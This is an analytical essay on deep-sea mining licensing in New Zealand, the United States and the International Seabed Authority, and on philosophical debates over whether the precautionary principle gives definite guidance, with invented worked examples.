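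Samoa News' *Mining sector says Taranaki seabed plan rejection 'embarrassing'* quotes Josie Vidal, the head of an industry group, complaining that the panel relied too much on the word "may", since what may happen also may not. The complaint is about the standard of proof. Vidal wanted evidence that harm would happen, while the panel thought a credible risk to a very small population was enough. The company's chairman said its application had fully addressed every concern.

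The company could have submitted more evidence before the final decision, due in March. Instead it withdrew on 19 February, saying it could not change the panel's mind (Te Ao Māori News, *Seabed miners quit South Taranaki fast-track bid*, 2026), so the panel never issued a final refusal.

The draft suggests that the facts mattered a good deal, because the project did badly even under a law that favours development. The fast-track system has not blocked mining in general. Its 39th approved project, on 4 December 2026, was a land-based iron sand mine at Taharoa, further up the same coast, according to News Wire's *New Zealand’s largest ironsand mine at Taharoa gets fast-track approval* (2026). But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording, because fast-track panels still have to consider parts of the 2012 Act, and the panel that wrote the draft could also read a Supreme Court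 judgment that listed the gaps in the company's earlier evidence.

### The American test

The Metals Company, based in Canada, wants to mine nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In April 2025 its American subsidiary applied for a permit under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. The regulator is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a scientific agency within the US Department of Commerce. NOAA has licensed seabed exploration since the 1980s but has never issued a permit for commercial mining.

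Before NOAA approves deep-sea mining, it must find that the mining cannot "reasonably be expected to result in a significant adverse effect" on the quality of the environment. It must take into account an environmental impact statement, a public study of the likely effects. On paper this is a fairly strict test, because NOAA cannot approve the mining without that finding, so a lack of evidence should count against the company.

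The test's strictness depends on the undefined word "significant". Suppose the company stripped the nodules from 10,000 square kilometres (an invented figure) over several decades. That would be about 15 per cent of the area it has applied for, but only about 0.2 per cent of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone (roughly 4.5 million square kilometres). An official who compared the damage with the whole zone could call it insignificant, but one who considered only the mined seabed could hardly reach that conclusion. The New Zealand judges at least required a committee to consider area and duration together. No court has yet had to decide what "significant" means for a commercial nodule mine.

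### The January 2026 rule and the larger application

A company used to need an exploration licence before it could apply for a commercial permit. In January 2026 NOAA changed its regulations so that a company with enough exploration data can apply for both at once. On 22 January The Metals Company filed the first combined application and increased the proposed mining area from about 25,000 to about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lithuania.

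The rule left in place the environmental finding, which only Congress can amend, but removed a stage at which officials could have examined the results of exploration under an American licence before considering a mine. This may matter little for a company that has already explored for more than a decade. But The Metals Company gathered most of its data while its subsidiaries explored under ISA contracts, so the American process is faster partly because it can rely on work done under the international one.

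On 28 April 2026, NOAA found the application in "full compliance", which the trade magazine WorkBoat explains meant only that it contained the information NOAA needed to continue the review. The company announced the finding on 1 May. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reported that the application met all requirements under federal law, which makes the finding sound like an approval.

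The next step is certification, in which NOAA decides whether the company has the money and technical ability to mine and whether its plan meets the Act's requirements. NOAA received more than 1,600 public comments by 19 October and then postponed this decision from the end of October to mid-December, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). As of early December, it had not announced a decision. If NOAA certifies the application, it still has to publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments and complete a final version before deciding on the permit.

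Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, told an industry conference in Japan that the agency would issue its first commercial permit within 12 months, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. Van Dyke, who supports the industry, also reports that Noble insisted on environmental standards and public access to monitoring data. If the account is accurate, Noble promised a permit before NOAA had completed the study that its environmental finding must be based on. The finding could still affect the permit's conditions, but it seems unlikely to lead to a refusal.

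In May, NOAA certified a separate application to explore an area called USA-B, and conservation groups sued over it on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) alleges that NOAA did not let the public see studies of the likely effects or evidence that the company qualified for a licence. Because the suit concerns procedure, the court may not have to decide how much harm is significant, even if the groups win.

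### Mining without the International Seabed Authority

The area The Metals Company wants to mine partly overlaps areas under ISA exploration contracts. Two of its subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, hold such contracts. The United States and its critics disagree about whether an American permit could lawfully authorise mining there.

The United States considers seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables. It has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a treaty does not normally bind a country that has not accepted it. In the 1980 Act, Congress claimed a right to regulate what American citizens and companies do on the seabed, but not sovereignty over it. President Reagan restated this position in 1983, after refusing to sign the Convention.

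Critics reply that the rule against mining outside the ISA has become customary international law, which can bind countries without a treaty. About 170 parties have joined the Convention, and in 1970 the United States voted for a United Nations declaration that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind. The United States answers that the declaration was not binding and that it has objected to the Convention's mining system from the start. A country that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming can sometimes be exempt from it. Whether the United States objected early and consistently enough is debatable, and no international court seems likely to decide soon. The Seabed Disputes Chamber has no general power to hear a case against a country outside the Convention.

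Under the 1980 Act, NOAA must find that a permit would not conflict with obligations under any treaty in force for the United States. The finding does not cover customary law, so an official could make it without deciding whether the critics are right.

The company's partners and subsidiaries are more legally exposed than the American government. Switzerland, where the mining ship's supplier Allseas is based, has joined the Convention, as have Canada, Nauru and Tonga. Members must ensure that their nationals comply with the Convention's mining rules, and may not recognise rights to minerals obtained outside those rules. A buyer in a member state could therefore face a challenge over metal from the mine. Greenpeace (2026) argues that the ISA has a legal duty to investigate how far the two subsidiaries and their subcontractors are involved in the American application, and to consider enforcement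 if they have breached their contracts.

### Choosing a more lenient regulator

Both companies moved to a different regulator after meeting obstacles with the first. Trans-Tasman Resources left the EPA process for one designed to approve projects faster. The Metals Company turned to the US government while the ISA was still negotiating its rules, and kept its ISA contracts.

The wording of the American test, "no significant adverse effect", could be stricter than "effective protection", depending on how officials interpret each. The American route appeals to the company mainly because NOAA has rules in force and the US government wants mining to start. A licensing test cannot constrain an applicant who can get permission elsewhere, so its effect depends partly on whether other routes exist and who controls them.

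An applicant's ability to leave may also influence the regulator it leaves. Some ISA delegates may accept weaker wording to bring companies back, although a US permit could anger other governments into supporting a moratorium. In New Zealand, changing regulators did not help the company. The fast-track panel found many of the problems that had concerned the courts, which suggests that a more favourable law does little for an applicant whose evidence is still weak.

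### Separating the words from everything else

The table compares the wording with the results.

| Decision | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Tasman, June 2014 | Favour caution; adaptive management allowed | Refused |
| Chatham Rock, February 2015 | Favour caution; adaptive management allowed | Refused |
| Trans-Tasman, August 2017 | Favour caution; protect from pollution; no adaptive management for discharges | Approved on a casting vote, later quashed |
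| Trans-Tasman, February 2026 | Harm not out of proportion to benefits | Refused in draft, then withdrawn |
| The Metals Company | No significant adverse effect | Undecided |

In New Zealand, the only approval came under the strictest wording, and the project fared worse under the wording most favourable to developers. The statutes alone would have been a poor guide to these results. However, the evidence and the decision-makers also changed between applications, so the table cannot show how much either mattered.

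The tied vote of 2017 isolates the influence of the deciders, but it may exaggerate how much they matter in general, because close cases are the ones that split committees and reach the Supreme Court. A company whose plan would obviously fail the test has little reason to spend millions on an application, and one with a weak plan may improve it before applying. The words may therefore decide many cases that leave no public record. Trans-Tasman's further studies after 2014 could be an example, since the first refusal gave it a reason to learn more about the effects of its mine.

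The Metals Company's application can show even less until NOAA decides it. A permit would not prove that the environmental finding is a formality, because NOAA might have good evidence that the damage would be small. A refusal would be more informative, because the government strongly favours mining. The comparison would be cleaner if a subsidiary of the company also applied to the ISA to mine part of the same area. Two regulators would then judge the same nodules, on largely the same data, under differently worded standards, although their politics would still differ.

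## Whether the precautionary principle says anything definite

The New Zealand committee that split two against two in 2017 had a legal duty to favour caution, and each pair could claim to be doing so. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since at least 1991 about whether such disagreements arise because the cases are hard or because the precautionary principle has too little content to settle them. Critics say the principle is vague, forbids every option and contradicts the rules of rational choice. It matters which criticism is right, because a legislature could fix vagueness by adding definitions, but definitions would not help if no rational person could follow the principle.

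### The charge of vagueness

Daniel Bodansky, a scholar of international environmental law, wrote in 1991 that the precautionary principle was "too vague to serve as a regulatory standard". His criticism applies only to the principle's use in regulation. A treaty can state a broad aim without telling anyone exactly what to do, but an official needs a standard for deciding which plans to approve.

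Turner and Hartzell think better drafting cannot solve the problem, because each attempt to make the principle more precise makes it less plausible. They try to repair the Wingspread wording in stages. It does not specify who must take precautions, so they assign the duty to whoever carries out or contributes to the risky activity. But then it is unclear whether shoppers contribute to the risks of genetically modified crops by buying food made from them, especially if it is unlabeled. The wording also covers both human health and the environment, which can conflict. Modified crops might relieve hunger while endangering wild species, and the principle does not specify which should take priority.

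Their last repair is to require the precautions that the person judges most effective. But people invoke the principle when they do not understand the causes of a possible harm, and without that understanding they can hardly tell which precaution would work best. If biologists do not know whether sediment or dissolved metal would do more damage around a nodule mine, they cannot tell the company which to reduce first.

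This point holds for finely targeted precautions, but blunt ones require less knowledge. Leaving a large area unmined, well away from the collector, would protect the animals there from most of the harm a mine might do, whatever the mechanism. Not knowing how an activity causes harm may therefore be a reason to prefer simple limits on its size and location to clever engineering.

Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, quote Bodansky's complaint and accept that the lack of a clear definition is a problem. They argue that other rules are no clearer, such as a rule to reduce risks only where science justifies it. They admit that this defence is weak, because court decisions and official guidance clarify the loose wording of older rules. Their main reply is that precaution can be clarified in the same way, and that legislatures can specify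 what the principle leaves open. Sweden's chemicals law of 1985, for example, required a "reasonable scientific foundation" before precautions applied.

The history of "adequate protection" supports this reply, since American regulators gave that phrase a working meaning without changing its wording. A vague principle can also guide officials before it has such a history. An official who cannot say exactly where "precautionary" begins can still reject a plan with no baseline survey and no monitoring. But a serious applicant's plan is likely to be a borderline case, where the word helps least. Bodansky's charge is therefore fair against a new statute that offers only the word, but it becomes weaker as regulators and courts decide cases under the statute.

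### Too weak to matter or too strong to follow

Cass Sunstein argues that weak versions of the principle are trivial, because nobody sensible thinks that governments must wait for certainty, and that strong versions forbid the precautions they require. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) likewise calls the Rio wording a truism.

Sandin and colleagues find the Rio wording of little philosophical interest because it only bars one bad argument for delay. It could still be useful at a licensing hearing, where it would stop a company from opposing a monitoring condition merely because nobody has proved that the mine is harmful. People do make that argument, and Turner and Hartzell think the Rio drafters were answering sceptics who wanted to postpone limits on greenhouse gases until all the evidence was in. A truism can be worth putting into law if powerful people ignore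 it, but this one does not determine whether a regulator should grant a licence.

Sunstein's case against the strong versions is more serious. *Precautions & nature* calls them incoherent, and the abstract of *Au-delà du principe de précaution* says that regulation always creates risks of its own, so the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". In Sunstein's view, the principle gives no guidance because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

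If the official refuses the nodule mine and manufacturers still want nickel and cobalt, mining companies might dig more on land, for example in Indonesia, where nickel deposits lie under rainforest. Clearing the forest could wipe out species and pollute the water that villages depend on. An official who must avoid any step that might do serious harm could therefore neither approve the mine, because of the seabed, nor refuse it, because of the forest. A small trial mine would be ruled out for both reasons, since it would disturb some of the seabed and leave most of the demand to mines on land.

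Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice some risks more readily than others. They tend to feel losses from a new activity more strongly than the benefits they give up by refusing it, and to assume that nature is safe if left alone. Someone who pictures an untouched seabed may therefore be sure that precaution means refusing to mine it, while someone who lives beside a nickel mine may be just as sure that precaution means allowing seabed mining.

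One answer is to examine the supposed harm of refusing a licence as closely as the harm of mining. Refusing a licence leads to more land mining only if nodules would have replaced metal from land. They might instead add to the total supply, lower prices and encourage people to use more metal. Some electric-car batteries already contain neither nickel nor cobalt, so demand may also grow less than miners expect. An official who accepted the land-mining argument without evidence would be treating the two risks unequally.

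Sandin and colleagues answer the related charge that caution about one risk leads to carelessness about another. They argue that this happens only if the decision-maker frames the problem too narrowly, and that any other decision rule would then fail in the same way. A cost-benefit study of the nodule mine that left out the forest would also be wrong. The reply works, but it makes the decision harder, because an official who considers both places has to compare the loss of deep-sea animals with the loss of forest species, and "be precautionary" provides no scale for that comparison.

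Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that forbids every possible serious harm, whoever causes it. A principle with a higher harm threshold avoids the objection if one option could cause harm above that threshold and another could not. Whether this is true of seabed mining depends on the metal market as well as on the threshold.

### When any catastrophe is possible

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a similar problem for what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Turner and Hartzell explain his objection by comparing it with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics replied that God might instead punish people who believe only to protect themselves. If the mere possibility of punishment is reason enough, it supports both belief and unbelief.

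The catastrophe principle also gives contradictory answers about mining nodules. It forbids mining because mining might destroy a microbe that would have provided the cure for a future plague, yet it requires mining because a shortage of metals might lead to a war between major powers. There is little evidence for either outcome, but the principle can be applied without any.

Defenders reply that precaution needs some evidence of danger. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle, says its supporters and critics both seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. Sandin and colleagues found no authoritative text that required precautions without evidence. Swedish fishermen complained that a proposed environmental code would prevent them from fishing at all, since any fishing might do some damage, but they were reading the principle more strictly than its supporters do.

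Regulators can also ignore risks below a fixed cut-off, an approach known as *de minimis*. Sandin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary food dye with a 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of giving a person cancer over a 70-year lifetime. If ten billion people ate the dye all their lives, the expected number of cancers would be one billionth of a case. Regulators can disregard this risk if they know it is below the cut-off, even if they don't know its exact size.

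These replies answer Manson's objection fairly well, but they can leave Sunstein's problem unsolved. The courts' triggers, such as "plausible indications" of risk, would exclude both the plague and the war. They would not necessarily exclude the Indonesian forest, because there is good evidence that mining damages forests.

### Peterson's impossibility result

Martin Peterson, one of the philosophers who had defended the principle in 2002, later became one of its best-known critics. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems to the effect that the principle cannot serve as a rule for choosing between actions without breaking other requirements of rational choice. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, restates the argument for non-specialists with four conditions:

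- **Precaution.** If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, choose the act that is less likely to do so. (A more careful version applies only if the risks are not negligible and the difference between them is large enough.)
- **Archimedes.** If the chances of ordinary good outcomes become worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in at least one case, choose it.
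- **Total order.** A person can compare any two acts, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

"Fatal" here describes any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions, though each looks reasonable.

A small lottery shows where the conflict comes from. Each lottery below has 1,000 tickets, and the player draws one. (The numbers are invented.)

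| Outcome | Tickets in lottery A | Tickets in lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Win $1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Win $10 | 490 | 595 |
| Die | 10 | 5 |

Lottery B has fewer large prizes than A but is also less likely to kill the player. Under the Archimedes condition, some cut in the number of fatal tickets exactly makes up for the smaller chance of a large prize. Suppose a cut of five tickets does this for the player, so that A and B are equally attractive. Precaution still requires the player to prefer B, provided that halving the risk of death is a large enough difference, and the player cannot prefer B while finding the two lotteries equally attractive.

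Peterson concludes that people should give up precaution as a decision rule, because the other three conditions are fundamental to rationality. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of the proof but rejects some of its premises, above all the Archimedes condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof and which is not part of standard decision theory. People accept the precautionary principle because they think catastrophes differ in kind from ordinary losses, so they never agreed that a better chance of ordinary gains could exactly compensate for a higher chance of catastrophe. The contradiction then shows only that the precaution and Archimedes conditions express opposite views.

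Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's formulation of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. The example is a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant, and the details below are illustrative additions. Sealing a pipe would kill the team if one particular device exploded, which has a 10 per cent chance. Closing a valve would kill them if any of five other devices exploded, each with a 5 per cent chance, and no two could explode together. Closing the valve is more dangerous, with a total risk of 25 per cent, but Peterson's condition recommends closing it because 5 per cent is lower than 10.

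Stefánsson replies that the five explosions should count as one outcome, since the team dies in each. To deal with examples where several different catastrophes are possible, Stefánsson would restrict Peterson's condition to cases with only one, because failing even in these simple cases is a problem for a general principle. The lottery has only one fatal outcome, so the repair team example does not affect it.

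Boyer-Kassem's other objection is that officials often cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone rank their likelihoods, and that precaution matters most in those cases. The deep seabed is a good example. This objection limits where the theorem applies, but it doesn't show how an official should decide in the cases it excludes. Peterson (2017) replied to all the objections in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* and kept the original conclusion, while Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

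More recent work makes Archimedes harder to reject. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that the conflict arises if, in even one pair of options, a person may reasonably choose the one with the substantially higher risk of catastrophe. In the lottery, it is enough that the player may choose A. The proof does not require exact compensation or assume that people can compare all outcomes.

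Most people accept some choices of this kind. They drive to a restaurant when they could eat more safely at home, and Stefánsson points out that most people support artificial intelligence research despite warnings of catastrophe. Defenders of precaution usually do not want to forbid all such choices either. The theorem gives them a good reason to drop the claim that a substantial difference in catastrophic risk always decides the choice, but it does not show that giving extra weight to catastrophe is irrational. Once they drop that claim, they have to explain how much ordinary benefit can justify how much risk, which the word "precaution" does not specify.

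### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Some philosophers have tried to give the principle definite content. The simplest proposal is maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can estimate them. But it ignores every outcome except the worst, so a person who always followed it would give up a large, likely benefit to avoid a slight, unlikely loss.

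The political philosopher John Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a poor rule and defended it only for the unusual case in which people choose their society's principles without knowing what position they will have in it. Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that the core of the precautionary principle is maximin restricted to cases that resemble Rawls's. In these cases, decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Those outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes Manson's far-fetched catastrophes.

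Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, criticise this approach in climate policy. They argue that because Rawls's choice was a thought experiment, he could define it exactly, but real governments face many different decisions, and nobody knows in enough detail how to build a carbon-free energy system quickly. The measures against warming also carry serious risks, so it is misleading to assume that the cautious option has only minor drawbacks.

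A mining licence fits Gardiner's conditions better in one respect, because a regulator decides on a particular company's plan. The requirement that gains matter little is harder to meet. The company, its sponsoring state and buyers of the metals would all say the gains matter, and the regulator has to judge whether they are right as part of the decision. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects more broadly that several different practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than any single core principle.

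### Steel's tests of consistency and cost

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) lets the principle apply to more cases. Steel begins with a version in Manson's form, which specifies a kind of damage, a level of knowledge and a remedy. One such version, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, applies where "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists whereby an activity can lead to a catastrophe", and requires people to end or significantly restrict the activity.

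Steel then requires the precaution to be proportionate. The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out, and people should choose a less costly precaution among those that pass this test. This directly answers Sunstein. If closing the seabed to mining could itself cause a catastrophe by a plausible mechanism, an official could not use that version of the principle to justify the closure. If a version rules out every option, Steel would replace it with another, such as one with a higher threshold of harm.

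### One mine, several answers

The following invented example shows how far these proposals determine a decision. An official can approve a full-scale nodule mine, approve a small mine with close monitoring, or refuse. Damage from the mine will either stay local or spread through the region. The figures give the overall value of each result in arbitrary units, with refusal set at zero.

| Option | Damage stays local | Damage spreads |
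|---|---|---|
| Full-scale mine | +100 | −1,000 |
| Small mine | +30 | −40 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The usual method in decision theory is to maximise expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that damage would spread, the expected values are:

full-scale mine = 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

small mine = 30(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 30 − 70*p*

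The full-scale mine is the best option if *p* is below about 7 per cent, the small mine if *p* is between about 7 and 43 per cent, and refusal if *p* is higher.

| Method | Decision |
|---|---|
| Expected value, *p* = 5% | Full-scale mine (45, against 26.5 for the small mine) |
| Expected value, *p* = 20% | Small mine (16, against −120 for the full-scale mine) |
| Expected value, *p* = 50% | Refusal (0, against −5 for the small mine) |
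| Maximin | Refusal (worst result 0) |
| Gardiner | Refusal if gains above zero matter little; otherwise no answer |
| Steel, with a catastrophe defined as a loss of at least 500 | Small mine |
| Steel, with a catastrophe defined as a loss of at least 30 | Refusal |

If the threshold for catastrophe is 500, Steel's test requires the official to rule out the full-scale mine. The small mine and refusal both prevent the catastrophe, but the small mine sacrifices less possible gain, 70 units rather than 100. If the threshold is 30, the small mine's possible loss of 40 also counts as a catastrophe, and only refusal passes.

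The precautionary methods all rule out the full-scale mine where they give an answer, so they have some definite content. Expected value also rules it out unless the official is confident that *p* is low. The precautionary methods give different answers on whether a small mine is allowed, and this is likely to be the question in a real application, because few companies would submit a plan with an obvious risk of catastrophe.

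Now suppose that the company would respond to a refusal by mining at full scale under a more lenient regulator, so that refusal could also end in a loss of 1,000. Under maximin the official would approve the small mine, whose worst result is a loss of 40. Steel's test with the threshold at 500 would rule out refusal for the same reason it rules out the full-scale mine, so again only the small mine passes. To reach this answer, the official would have to consider what the company would do after a refusal, which a licensing statute might not permit.

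### Combining probabilities with caution

The choice between expected value and precaution may be less sharp than the table suggests. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to the worst outcomes without ignoring the others. Suppose the official thinks that damage has a 5 per cent chance of spreading but gives it the weight of a 10 per cent chance. The full-scale mine's value then falls from 45 to −10 and the small mine's falls only to 23, so the official approves the small mine.

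Stewart discusses another combination for cases where experts can give only a range of probabilities. The official first keeps every option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest. If the range is 5 to 20 per cent, the official rules out refusal because it is never the best option. The official then chooses the small mine, because its expected value is never below 16, while the full-scale mine's could be as low as −120. If the range extends to 50 per cent, the official keeps refusal as an option and chooses it, because the small mine's expected value could then be −5.

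Other philosophers reverse the order, so that the official rules out catastrophe first and then maximises expected value among the remaining options. In the table, this order would also favour the small mine unless *p* were above 43 per cent. Both procedures are coherent and more precise than anything in current mining law. But an official would still need figures for the value of an undamaged seabed, which economists and ecologists would dispute at least as much as the meaning of "precautionary".

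### Rules for how officials reason

Elizabeth Fisher, a professor of environmental law at Oxford, treats the precautionary principle as a legal principle about how public officials should make decisions when the science is uncertain. On her view, it affects which evidence officials must gather, how they deal with gaps and what reasons they must give, but it does not dictate the result.

Fisher's *Risk Regulation and Administrative Constitutionalism* (2007) links disputes about precaution to two views of good administration. On the instrumental view, an agency exists to carry out the legislature's instructions and should limit its own discretion with fixed methods such as quantitative risk assessment. On the deliberative view, legislators give an agency wide discretion because they cannot foresee the problems, and the agency should work out what is at stake by deliberating with experts and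 the public. People who hold the first view tend to find precaution arbitrary, whereas those who hold the second see it as a reason to consider more than quantitative estimates.

The court decisions fit Fisher's account quite well. In both *Pfizer* and the New Zealand iron-sand case, the judges examined how officials handled gaps in the evidence and did not have to decide how much harm was too much.

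Peterson rejects precaution as a decision rule but reaches a partly similar view. Peterson accepts it as a principle about what to believe, under which people assessing a risk should prefer a false alarm to a false reassurance. The example is a clinical trial in London in March 2006, in which researchers gave a new antibody to six healthy volunteers at almost the same time and all six became critically ill. If the researchers had presumed the drug dangerous, they might have treated one volunteer first and waited, which would have been a precaution short of banning the trial.

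For the nodule mine, this would mean making pessimistic assumptions about the plume wherever data were thin. Those assumptions can change the result, but officials would still have to choose how pessimistic to be.

A duty about reasoning is weak because an official can satisfy it and still approve almost anything. Agencies learn what courts want to read, and a well-advised agency could write carefully about uncertainty before reaching the decision it wanted all along. The duty does rule out some decisions, such as approving a mine without knowing which animals live at the site. It cannot show which pair on the New Zealand committee was right about how well the seabed would recover.

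### The objections applied to a licence

Ahteensuu (2007) separates the claim that the precautionary principle is flawed in itself from the claim that it is unsuitable for a particular kind of regulation. The distinction matters here because a licensing test is narrower than a complete guide to choice. It applies to one applicant's plan, and the law has already determined what happens if the plan fails.

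The rule "approve only if the plan is precautionary" avoids the paralysis in Sunstein's objection, because the official has to test the mine but not the refusal, and so can always make a lawful decision. However, the official may never consider the harm done by refusing. An official at the International Seabed Authority has no control over Indonesian nickel mines, and might reasonably leave them to Indonesian regulators. But if those regulators are lax, a strict seabed test could increase the total damage by shifting mining to Indonesia. Sunstein's argument is therefore a good reason to let officials consider the alternatives to a mine, though it doesn't show that the test is meaningless.

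Peterson's theorem matters less for licensing, because a pass mark does not rank options. Legislatures also deliberately reject the theorem's Archimedes condition when they set limits that no benefit can outweigh. American regulators are not allowed to consider cost when they define adequate protection, and under the majority's reading of New Zealand's law, a mine's profitability cannot justify unrepaired material harm. These limits are coherent, even if someone might think them too strict.

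Stefánsson presents a less familiar but more troublesome result, which is that officials cannot safely judge projects one at a time if the principle lets them ignore catastrophic risks below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 1 per cent chance that a region's ecosystem collapses, and three mines would each add about 0.4 per cent. Each mine would pass on its own, but together they would bring the risk to about 1.2 per cent. Stefánsson explains that a planner would have to evaluate every project at once to avoid this, which is not feasible.

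Licensing officials judge projects one at a time. A regional plan could give them a total allowance of risk to divide among applicants, but the Authority's Commission takes applications in the order they arrive. The third company might be refused a licence for a plan identical to the first company's approved one, so whether a plan counted as precautionary would depend on when the company applied.

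Vagueness is the most serious objection to a licensing test, because the official must approve or refuse a particular plan. Gardiner and Steel show that the principle can have definite content once someone specifies which outcomes are realistic and which losses are unacceptable. In the worked example, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 500 to 30 changed the decision on a small mine from approval to refusal. A statute that requires only a "precautionary" plan leaves the official to choose that threshold.

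## Why lawmakers leave a test undefined, and when courts allow it

Lawmakers who require a "precautionary" plan could set the threshold for catastrophe themselves. Some leave it open because a precise rule would take too much work to write, or because nobody knows enough to write a good one. Others do it because they can't agree, or because they want to give the regulator discretion.

### The cost of writing a rule

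Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Lawmakers who write a rule work out once how much harm is worth preventing, whereas under a standard applicants and officials must work it out in every case. Rules therefore usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule tends to cost less overall when many similar cases arise.

Suppose a legislature is choosing between a numerical limit on a mine's sediment plume and a requirement that the plan be "precautionary". (All the figures are invented.)

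| Cost | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it | $6 million | $1 million |
| Each application, for company and regulator together | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |

For *n* applications, the total costs in millions of dollars are:

rule = 6 + 0.1*n*

standard = 1 + 0.6*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same at ten applications. The standard is cheaper for five ($4 million against $6.5 million), but the rule is much cheaper for a hundred ($16 million against $61 million). Millions of people drive, so choosing a speed limit is well worth the effort. The International Seabed Authority has never decided a mining application, and might receive only a few dozen over several decades.

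A rule for a new activity is more expensive because the legislature may have to replace it. If the first mine showed that the plume's thickness mattered more than its area, the legislature would have to rewrite the rule. If that cost another $5 million, the break-even point would rise from ten applications to 20.

Kaplow's other argument for rules is that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. This matters less for a licence, because the company can't start mining until the official has decided. But the company has to design its collector years earlier, and under a vague standard it may choose a design that the official later rejects.

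A saving of a few million dollars in drafting costs is small beside the value of a mine or the damage it might do, so it shouldn't decide whether lawmakers define the test. A better reason to start with an undefined standard is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write a specific rule. That reason weakens as officials decide cases, provided they publish their reasoning and follow it in later decisions. "Adequate protection" acquired much of its meaning this way.

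### Agreement and discretion

Negotiators who would never agree on a numerical limit can often agree on an undefined term. In the Authority's negotiations, the phrase "precautionary principle or precautionary approach as appropriate" allows states that want a strict test and states that want a lenient one to accept the same sentence, but it leaves their disagreement to the Legal and Technical Commission.

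A vague test also lets politicians take credit for protecting the environment while a regulator takes the blame for each decision. A more respectable motive is that lawmakers can't foresee what officials will learn. When governments negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention, many people thought the deep seabed was almost lifeless and that mining would do no serious harm there. A numerical limit set then would have reflected that mistake. Officials could interpret the undefined term "serious harm" in light of later discoveries, although the negotiators may have left it undefined partly because they didn't expect it to matter.

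### The contest over "serious harm"

The Authority's attempts between 2014 and 2019 to define "serious harm" show who gains when a term stays undefined. The evidence consists of eight drafts of the exploitation regulations, 267 written submissions from six consultations, and interviews with five former members of the Commission or the Secretariat. Only 23 of the 54 submissions from environmental groups and 14 of the 32 from private mining contractors gave a usable view on how to define the term.

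The environmental groups wanted to borrow "significant adverse impacts" from the United Nations' guidelines on deep-sea fishing, which judge damage by its lasting effects on populations, habitats and species. They also asked for mining-specific thresholds and for decisions based on the best available science.

The contractors wanted the Authority to measure harm against the whole Clarion-Clipperton Zone, so that severe damage to one mine site might not count as serious. They also wanted the definition to cover only "unlawful" harm. Nauru Ocean Resources proposed that damage should count only if it exceeded what the approved plan had predicted, or came from a wrongful or unapproved act. Under that definition, destroying a species would not count as serious harm if the company had accurately predicted the loss and still won approval.

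A January 2017 discussion paper defined serious harm as a "significant adverse change", the wording already in the exploration regulations. An August 2017 draft replaced this with any effect that was more than negligible, or that the Authority had not judged acceptable. The drafters took this text from a 1990 proposal but left out its ecological criteria. Environmental groups objected that the Authority could now decide for itself what was acceptable. In June 2018 the drafters restored "significant adverse change" and added that the "Best Available Scientific Evidence" should inform the decision.

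The environmental groups probably influenced the change, since it followed their complaints and few states had commented on the definition. One former Secretariat member recalled discussing the scientific wording with a representative of an environmental group. But nobody can say how much difference the groups made, because the Commission meets in private and publishes no minutes, and Tonga and a group of African states had made similar criticisms. The contractors got neither of their main requests in this period.

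The contractors may still have done better in practice. The groups had won back the phrase "significant adverse change", but none of the drafts from June 2018 to March 2019 defined it, so it had no threshold. The reference to the best evidence was also weaker than it seemed, because the Authority has no separate scientific committee to judge which evidence is best. The Commission does this, and its members at the time were mostly lawyers and geologists. Without a definition or a scientific committee, a company that designs its own surveys and proposes its own measures of harm can have a lot of influence over what counts as significant.

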